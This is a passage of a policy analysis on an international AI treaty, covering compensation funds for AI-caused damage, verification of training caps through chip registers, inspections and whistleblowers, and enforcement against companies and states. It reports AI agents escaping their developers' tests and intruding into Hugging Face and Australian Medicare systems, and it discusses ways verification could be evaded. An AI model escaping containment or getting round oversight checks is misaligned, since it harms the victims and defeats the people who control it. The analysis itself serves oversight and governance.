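Companies disagree about who should pay. At a conference in New York in early December, the head of Kraft Heinz, Steve Cahillane, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" for the creators of AI models, though he was unsure who should pay for attacks. Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, compared the question to whether computer manufacturers should be liable for harm people do with their machines. Both remarks come from *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), a Reuters report. Vahdat's comparison is much better suited to a criminal misusing a model than to an agent escaping from its own developer.

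### A $5 billion accident

Suppose a laboratory's AI agent damages banks, ports and government offices in 40 countries, causing $5 billion in losses. All the countries belong to a treaty that directs claims to the laboratory and limits each tier of compensation.

| Who pays | Limit | Payment | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory, through compulsory insurance | $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
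| A pool of all frontier developers | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| The laboratory's home state | $600 million | $600 million | $1.9 billion |
| All member states together | $400 million | $400 million | $1.5 billion |

The four tiers pay $3.5 billion, or 70% of the losses. If everyone receives the same share of their losses, the Barbadian bank gets $14 million of the $20 million it lost. If governments suffered $1 billion of the losses and put their claims last, as France did, the same money would cover 87.5% of the private losses. The bank would then get $17.5 million, and the governments would get nothing.

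The developers could pay into the pool after the accident, as oil companies do, in proportion to their revenue. If their combined revenue was $300 billion, each would owe 0.5% of its own revenue, so a developer with $60 billion would pay $300 million. If the laboratory had no insurance, the pool could cover its tier as well, and the same developer would owe $500 million. That would give the developer a strong reason to report competitors that were running dangerous tests without insurance.

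The oil funds already face the risk that responsible companies will have to pay for the others. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* describes how some tankers that carry Russian oil have doubtful insurance, and how the 1992 Fund may have to pay more if an owner or insurer does not.

### How far the comparison holds

A claimant against the 1992 Fund, which compensates victims of tanker oil spills, must prove that the damage came from a ship. Investigators can usually do this because a tanker spills in one place and the oil can be matched to it. Proof would be harder to find for an AI agent, which may run in several countries at once and whose break-in can look like the work of a human hacker. If an AI fund required proof that an AI system caused the damage, many genuine victims would lose their claims. Without that requirement, the fund could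 end up paying for ordinary cybercrime.

Criminals also use AI, and Reuters reports that AI-assisted hackers compromised the websites of more than 100 companies within weeks in the autumn of 2026. If developers had to cover every such attack, the fund would become a general insurance scheme against online attacks. A workable fund would first cover harm caused by agents that escaped or acted outside their instructions, and would pay for criminal misuse only if the developer had failed to secure the model. If developers had to keep and disclose logs, the fund's staff could check a claim even when the victim could not prove it.

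Insurers know a good deal about oil spills because the compensation funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents in over 45 years, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). They have no comparable record for AI agents, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Insurers also had almost no record of reactor accidents when the United States set up its nuclear scheme in 1957. They offered limited cover, and the government promised to pay beyond it. The lack of a record for AI agents is therefore a reason to start with low insurance requirements backed by public money, and to shift the cost to the industry as claims accumulate.

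The hardest cases have no clear accident, such as the biased systems and the gradual loss of reliable public information that Tran mentions. Nobody could say when such harm began or how much of it one company had caused, so a compensation fund is the wrong way to address it. Even a simple intrusion may stay hidden for years. Nuclear law generally allows ten years for claims over property and thirty for injuries, because radiation can take decades to cause illness. An AI treaty could start the time limit on the day the victim discovered the intrusion.

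### Should liability have a limit?

Insurers will not sell unlimited cover, so if a company must insure all of its liability, that liability has to be limited. A limit also lets the other developers estimate what they might owe the pool. Tran recounts that American companies in the 1950s hesitated to build reactors without a limit. The need to encourage investment is a weak reason to limit liability for AI, since companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI with no limit on their liability.

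A better argument for a limit on liability is that laboratories might accept strict liability, the jurisdiction of foreign courts and compulsory insurance if they knew the most they could lose. Victims need these concessions more than they need unlimited liability. The Barbadian bank would be better off with a reliable $14 million than with an unlimited claim that it cannot enforce.

The argument against a limit is that it protects the company from the cost of the worst accidents. In the example, suppose an extra safeguard would have cut the damage from $5 billion to $2 billion. The laboratory would still have paid $1 billion under its own tier. If it provided a fifth of the pool's money, it would have saved only $100 million, through a lower levy, while everyone else would have been $2.9 billion better off.

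Limits also tend to be too low and to stay that way. The 1992 Fund's ceiling has been 203 million SDR since 2003, and *Circular 01.26* (2026), from the shipping insurer UK P&I Club, gives the same figure. American prices have risen by about three-quarters since then, so the ceiling buys over 40% less. Japan puts no limit on what a reactor's operator owes, but the operator at Fukushima could pay compensation for the 2011 accident only because the state advanced the money. That compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 30 times the minimum in the western European scheme.

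The two sides could compromise by limiting only what a laboratory owes without proof of fault. Shipowners lose their limit if they caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. That test is too lenient for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and ordinary carelessness should remove the limit. The pool and the governments would pay victims first and then sue the careless laboratory for the rest, so the bank in Bridgetown would not have to wait for a verdict.

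## How compliance could be checked

A treaty could impose unlimited liability on careless laboratories, but only if their carelessness could be detected. A cap on training also needs evidence, because each party will want to know that its rivals are obeying it. Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification tools as processes that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, so verification can be useful without amounting to proof.

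Verification checks whether a developer followed the rules, whereas the evaluations described earlier examine how a model behaves. If a treaty required an evaluation, verification would establish that the developer had run it on the model it later released and had reported the true score. Following every rule doesn't guarantee that a model will pass, and an illegally large training run can still produce a harmless model.

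### Breaches that leave traces

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can be used to run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next.

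A cyberattack may leave traces, but Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and Australia did not notice the Medicare intrusion. A duty to delete a dangerous model would be even harder to check. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

Careless internal testing is the least visible breach. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion, only the company's staff and records could have revealed the decision; satellite images could not. Machines can help to check limits on the size of a training run, but checking whether a developer has met its duties of care depends mostly on people and documents.

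### Declarations and registers

Checking usually starts with what each party declares. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND, inspectors then have two tasks. They must confirm that declarations of how large computers are used are accurate and that those uses are lawful, and they must establish that nobody is using large computers in secret.

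The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to register its clusters of AI chips, with their locations and serial numbers. Parties would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A false declaration would itself be a breach, and would be easier to prove than a secret training run because inspectors would only need to find an undeclared cluster.

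Many chips are already hard to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked for large sites in public sources, so governments with access to sales records could locate more. Smuggled chips have no such records, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

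New chips are easier to track because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the advanced processors. Taiwan's disputed status could keep it out of a treaty, but international inspectors already visit its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. An AI treaty could copy that arrangement.

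The time a chip takes to answer signals from computers at known locations could also help to show where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from another machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that could be in place within about a year. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks.

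### How small a cluster matters

A register has to ignore some chips, or it would cover hobbyists. The draft agreement exempts groups of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in a common number format, an unregistered group would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

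or about five years, to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because they assume a less precise format, which doubles the rated speed, and 50% use of it.

The parties could set the size of the exemption by deciding the minimum time a secret run should take. If they chose one year, they could exempt groups of up to 79 chips at the slower speed, but only 32 at the faster one. Raising the cap to 10²⁶ FLOP would let them exempt groups a hundred times larger. A strict cap therefore requires a much longer register and more inspectors.

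The table uses the slower speed and compares each run with the draft's timetable for finding clusters.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding it after the treaty starts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |

Inspectors who met these targets would usually arrive before a secret run could finish. A run at one of the largest data centres could finish before they arrived, so somebody would have to be monitoring those sites before the treaty took effect. At the faster speed, 1,000 chips would need only 12 days to finish a run, and inspectors would lose most of their margin.

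The targets for small clusters look optimistic. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a powerful home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the search to become difficult below 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

Better algorithms would cause such a fall. After three years of the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier, 16 chips could produce in 67 days what now takes them five years. To restore the five-year delay, the register would have to cover every chip. Barnett cites estimates of annual improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, 16 chips would need only a month after one year of progress. The register, like the cap, therefore depends on the draft's research ban.

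Someone could also spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if the connections between them caused no delay. The draft would count linked groups as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the link. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents. The paper takes seriously Milton Mueller's objection that governing AI computation would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

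That objection applies most strongly to searching for buildings. A hundred such sites would need 1,600 chips, which would have to be bought from someone for about $50 million in total. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, although tracking does little about chips already sold without records.

### What inspectors could learn

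| Means | What it can establish | Secrets it may expose | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and registers | Which chips a party admits to having, and where | The size and location of its computing power | Yes, but tracing older chips would take time |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a building holds and whether they are on | Layout, customers and military work | Yes |
| Satellites and electricity records | That a large data centre exists | Fairly little | Yes, for large sites |
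| Sensors and devices attached to chips | Whether the work resembles training | Possibly code and data | Mostly needs development |
| Secure checks of past work | Whether a computer ran what its owner declared | Weights, code and data if security fails | Needs years of development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, skipped tests and ignored warnings | Anything the person knows | Yes |

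The draft agreement would give inspectors continuous access to registered sites. They could also make a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host government would have to let them in within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it.

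The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a survey of 5,000 industrial buildings wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 50 false alarms to rule out, so they would need other evidence to decide which sites to inspect.

**Power and hardware.** Researchers are trying to tell what a chip is doing without reading its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use of models and work unrelated to AI, and also during training hidden within declared ordinary use. Success on one laboratory chip would not show that the method works in a data centre whose owner wants to defeat it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside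 world, so that inspectors would not have to rely on every chip.

Restricting the connections may be simpler than interpreting the signals. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. Such a group could answer written questions but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the code. On its own, a group would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the slower speed used above.

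**Secure checks of past work.** An operator could keep a record of every job its chips perform. Inspectors would pick some jobs at random and repeat them in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the code. If 1% of the entries were false, repeating 300 randomly chosen jobs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry.

The operator would also have to account for nearly all of its chips' time. In a month, 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁶ useful operations. If the records left 1% of that capacity unexplained, that would be enough for a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips break down and stand idle, so honest operators might struggle to meet this standard. Rivals would also have to build the shared data centre and agree that it was secure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

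**Interviews and whistleblowers.** People can reveal breaches that no sensor would detect, such as a manager's decision to skip a test. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With only 20 people involved, the chance that at least one blows the whistle falls to 18%. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the real chance could be much lower. The draft agreement is meant to raise it by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum and by cancelling contracts that require silence.

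Governments could also use these powers for repression, for example by using a list of AI researchers and their jobs to stop critics from leaving the country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could misuse verification methods, and that research on these methods could help people evade a treaty. Inspectors should therefore collect only the information they need, and an independent body should hear complaints about them.

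Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If three methods each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss one in eight. The hardware methods can probably be circumvented until research improves them. Until then, as Scher and Thiergart argue, physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but it exposes more secrets.

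### Nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that covers all their nuclear material. The states declare their material, and inspectors check the amounts, apply seals and install cameras. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues.

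The IAEA also bases its detection deadlines on how long a cheating state would need to make a weapon. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes much longer to turn into a weapon.

Iraq's secret nuclear programme exposed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and accounted for the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for a secret site. The programme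 came to light after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

In 1997 the IAEA approved an Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also take samples from surfaces, where tiny particles may reveal undeclared work. Scher and colleagues report that 144 states allow this wider access, which is still optional. An AI agreement should give inspectors access to undeclared sites from the start.

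Compliance would be harder to check for AI than for nuclear material in several ways. Model weights can be copied, unlike enriched uranium. Secret enrichment may leave detectable particles, while a finished training run leaves no comparable residue. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability also falls threefold each year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors of AI would have one advantage, since advanced chips come from far fewer factories than uranium does from mines.

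The politics of AI inspections also differ from those of nuclear inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, although they allow some voluntarily. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China from inspections would miss most frontier developers. According to Finke, states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war threatened everyone. Governments may refuse similar access to their data centres until they fear AI as much.

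### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into the AI agents that states use. Such an agent would obey its government unless an instruction required it to breach a designated treaty. For example, it would refuse an official's order to attack a hospital's computers if the treaty prohibited the attack. Other governments could then spend less time monitoring the agent's actions, reducing the risk that monitoring would expose military or intelligence work.

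The main objection is that inspectors would have to verify the refusal itself. They would need to confirm that the agent refused in real use as well as in tests, that every government computer ran the approved version, and that nobody had retrained it since. The earlier example of removing safeguards showed that retraining can take very little computation. Secure chips might compare the running model with the approved one without revealing its weights, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a capable state. The check would also miss a different agent running on undeclared chips.

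An honest agent could still break a treaty without knowing it. Suppose a government asks 100 agents each to run part of a training job on 16 chips. Each part looks lawful, and no agent can see that the parts together exceed the treaty's cap. An agent that refused every job that might belong to a larger one would be nearly useless.

Training an agent to obey rules also does not guarantee that it will, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could probably make the systems of that time refuse to violate treaties after a few years of work, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable ones. The article does not cover agents that private companies deploy, although the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents belonged to a company. For now, a built-in refusal could reduce accidents and make it harder for one official to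 secretly break a treaty, but rival governments would still need to inspect each other's chips.

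## How the duties could be enforced, including against states that stay out

Catching a developer in an illegal training run achieves little unless the developer faces consequences. A government can fine a company, switch off its models or jail its managers, but no higher authority can do the same to a state. Other states can take it to court if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction, withhold things it wants, or make its trade more expensive.

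### Penalties for companies

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when

gain from the breach > chance of being caught × penalty.

The economist Gary Becker built the modern theory of deterrence on this comparison in 1968. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide yearly turnover. For a developer with revenue of $60 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, which is only about 11 days' revenue.

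Suppose that skipping a required test would bring a new model out six weeks early and add $600 million in profit. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the expected fine is

0.2 × $1.8 billion = $360 million,

and the breach pays. It stops paying once the chance of being caught passes one in three. If the regulator usually imposed only a third of the maximum, the company would break even although it was certain to be caught. A treaty could avoid this by tying the fine to the gain. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed five times the gain, or $3 billion.

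A government can impose costs other than fines. The table assumes that the developer earns half its revenue from one model and a quarter of it in the EU.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| California's highest fine for one violation | $1 million, about nine minutes' revenue |
| The EU's highest fine | $1.8 billion, about 11 days' revenue |
| Suspension of its main model for 30 days | About $2.5 billion in lost sales |
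| Exclusion from the EU for a year | $15 billion in lost sales |

Unlike a fine, a suspension also removes the danger. It can work quickly if the government has authority over the company. According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, and the company took both offline to comply, although it thought the order unwarranted. But a regulator will hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks use every day, and it cannot suspend one whose weights are already public.

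Exclusion from a market is the most expensive penalty for a company, but the company can also choose to leave. If the developer earned only 5% of its revenue in the EU, at a profit margin of 25%, its profit there would be $750 million a year. One maximum fine would exceed two years of that profit, so leaving might look cheaper than staying.

**Directors.** Shareholders bear a company's fine, while the manager who skipped a safety test may keep a bonus. Personal liability corrects this. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies have had to certify their accounts, and wilfully certifying false ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. A treaty could require someone to certify a developer's safety report in the same way. Purely financial liability is weaker because companies insure their directors. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a claim that they had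 neglected the safety of the 737 MAX, and insurers paid the $237.5 million.

**Crimes.** Prison deters people whom no fine would deter, but prosecutors must usually prove intent or recklessness, and most AI accidents so far look like carelessness. The authorities must also be able to take the accused into custody. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, agents arrested one of its managers in Florida, and an American court sentenced him to seven years in prison. The former chief executive, also charged in the United States, stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens outside the EU. A treaty could oblige each party either to extradite suspects or to consider prosecuting them at home, as many criminal-law treaties do.

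Criminal penalties are therefore best suited to lying to inspectors and hiding training runs. Large fines and the power to suspend a model are more useful against ordinary carelessness, provided the regulator can use them.

### What the EU has done since August 2026

The European Commission gained most of these powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrections, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

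So far the Commission has asked companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer.

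In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from their tests. On 6 November it asked again, for the number of incidents and which of them had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The chance of being caught in the deterrence sum was well below one, even for companies that were cooperating.

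The answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The companies have a serious defence. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a reckless test breaks no rule as long as the model happens to stay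 contained. People familiar with the case suggested to Bloomberg that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That would be a better basis for enforcement, because a developer could be in breach even if no model escaped.

The Commission may also have too few people to enforce the rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Mätzler, the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These are a cheap way to raise the chance of detecting violations.

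### Pressure on states

When a party to a treaty fails to control its companies, the other parties can first try taking it to court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, in advance or for that dispute. The United States withdrew its general acceptance after Nicaragua sued it, and in October 1986 vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Court's judgment. An AI treaty could require its members to accept the Court's authority, but that would discourage the states whose membership matters most from joining.

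An injured state may also suspend some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, in proportion to the injury and without using force. Trade law relies on this, and the World Trade Organization can let a country raise tariffs against another that keeps an illegal one. Retaliating in kind works less well for safety. If the United States failed to stop a dangerous test, Australia would gain nothing by letting its own laboratories run such tests, so retaliation has to concern something else that the other side values.

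One such thing is access to benefits. A treaty body could withdraw a state's vote, its share of pooled computing power or its access to other parties' models. In June 2026 the G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, and a government that broke the rules could lose that status. Losing access would hurt Kenya far more than the United States, which already has the models, and it would hurt Kenyan hospitals more than the officials responsible for the breach.

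Export controls can be used against richer states. The American order to Anthropic was an export control, because foreigners needed a licence from the Commerce Department to use the models, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper. Controls on chips are even more effective, because a state without enough chips cannot train a large model. The Netherlands could in principle refuse to let ASML sell chipmaking machines to countries outside a treaty. But ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and Washington claims control over foreign products that contain enough American technology, so the European side could not easily withhold the machines from the United States.

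### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of trade limits drawing states into a treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 its parties stopped importing those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they stopped exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, and each new member made the loss larger. Countries outside the treaty were exempt if they could show that they followed its rules, which made the restrictions harder to attack as protectionism. By 2009 every member state of the UN had joined.

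Other factors besides the restrictions helped achieve this. Richer parties paid for poorer ones to change their factories, chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the United States, the largest producer, wanted the treaty. The protocol could enter into force only once countries that used two-thirds of the chemicals had ratified it, so the first members already made up most of the market. A similar rule based on computing power would keep early members of an AI treaty from being bound while most of their competitors were not, but it would also let the United States block the treaty by not ratifying it.

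AI models are also harder to stop at a border. A refrigerator has to pass through customs, but a user in Lyon can reach a model in Texas over the internet. Governments could still act against contracts and payments, and no large bank or hospital would secretly buy a forbidden service. Governments would have much more trouble with products made with a forbidden model, such as a car part it designed. The Montreal parties considered banning goods that were made with the ozone-destroying chemicals but did not contain them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

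### A mining company that changed states

The Metals Company, which in 2025 sought American permits to mine the international seabed, is the clearest current case of a company choosing a state outside a treaty. The Law of the Sea Convention has 172 parties, but the United States is not one of them (Alberts and Alegría, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*). The American government holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, open to any state that shows reasonable regard for others. The Seabed Authority and the European Commission dispute this.

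In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, let companies apply to explore and mine in one step. The Metals Company's American subsidiary did so the next day, for an area of 65,000 square kilometres instead of the 25,000 it had first proposed. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that parts of this area overlap with areas where the company's other subsidiaries hold contracts from the Authority. The company has kept its rights under the treaty while seeking rights from the US that conflict with it.

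The company does not yet have a permit. In November it expected a decision from NOAA by mid-December, but PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that NOAA is deciding only whether to certify the application. An environmental review and more public comment would follow. Conservation groups have already sued over the certification of a separate exploration application, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects to finish permitting in the first quarter of 2027.

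Others have followed it. Alberts and Alegría count at least seven companies with about a dozen applications to the United States. In the main mining zone of the Pacific, companies have obtained or requested from the United States about half as much area as the international system has designated for mining. Most of the requests came within about 18 months, while the Authority has been issuing contracts for 25 years. One large state outside a treaty can evidently draw companies away quickly, before any of them has mined commercially.

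The treaty's members can still apply pressure. The convention forbids them to recognise claims to the minerals made outside its rules, and The Metals Company may need processing plants abroad. If members refused to process or buy the metal, an American permit would be worth less. An AI developer that moved to escape a treaty would also need chips, electricity and customers, but it would not have to ship a physical product, and the American market alone might keep it in business.

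### Where governments stand

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want compulsory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access, and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The 22 endorsers include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The call is not binding, sets no thresholds and gives the proposed institution no power to punish.

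That week, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on climate policy, according to The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*. A framework convention contains general promises and sets up regular meetings where states then negotiate protocols with precise duties. States join more readily because they commit to little at first, but the protocols may never come or may fail. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol in about two and a half years. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol, which had no trade measures against outsiders. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada left when it was about to miss its target.

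The Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November was less specific. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a risk framework, which he wants countries to develop within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, as dpa-AFX notes, so his successor would have to hold governments to that timetable.

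Two days later the UN announced that a General Assembly committee had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The vote is a poor test of support for global rules. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes a text about the UN's role in non-military AI for development, its scientific panel and its dialogue on governance. The draft contains no controls on frontier models, and Norway, which had just called for such controls, voted against it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure, and the EU complained that the text was an attempt to influence another UN process in advance. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly is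 due to consider the draft in December, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

An earlier vote, in February 2026, is stronger evidence of American isolation. The Assembly had agreed in 2025 to create the scientific panel, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. It approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, AP (2026) reports. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

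China supports global governance of AI within the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should build a framework based on consensus "at an early date". He also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to American efforts to build supply chains without China. This position suits a country that is behind and wants access to foreign chips. Fu's reported remarks don't commit China to accepting inspections, but it is still worth proposing them, because a state that calls for international rules finds it harder to refuse.

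### The American argument

President Trump told the UN in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, gave the fullest reason in February, saying that the United States would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence and use to spread "controlled surveillance societies".

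The argument has better support than its slogans suggest. Rules constrain developers most where outsiders can detect a breach. American laboratories have competitors, journalists, employees who talk to the press and courts that can demand their records, while a secret laboratory in a closed state has few of these. The same treaty could therefore slow the United States while leaving its rival unconstrained. American voters can also replace a government that regulates badly, but not a majority in the General Assembly. The worry about who writes the rules has some basis, since North Korea co-sponsored the Russian draft. Treaties are also slow to change. A threshold fixed in 2026 may be useless by 2028, and a leading country can correct its own law faster than 193 governments can amend a treaty.

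Most of these are reasons to design a treaty carefully. The United States accepted Soviet inspectors at its missile sites in the 1980s because American inspectors could visit Soviet ones, and no UN majority controlled either country's inspections. A treaty on AI could likewise require equal access and give the decisions to a small council. The point about voters also applies to Australians, who had no vote over the laboratory whose agent entered their health insurance statistics. Trump gave a blunter reason after meeting Xi Jinping, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That reason holds only while the United States leads, and Scher and colleagues, cited earlier, estimate its lead at months.

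The reply is weakest on hidden breaches. Until inspectors can reliably detect a secret training run, the United States has a sound reason to refuse a cap on training. It has much less reason to refuse a duty to warn other countries, because it would not have to share any technology and American victims would receive warnings too.

### An agreement without the United States or China

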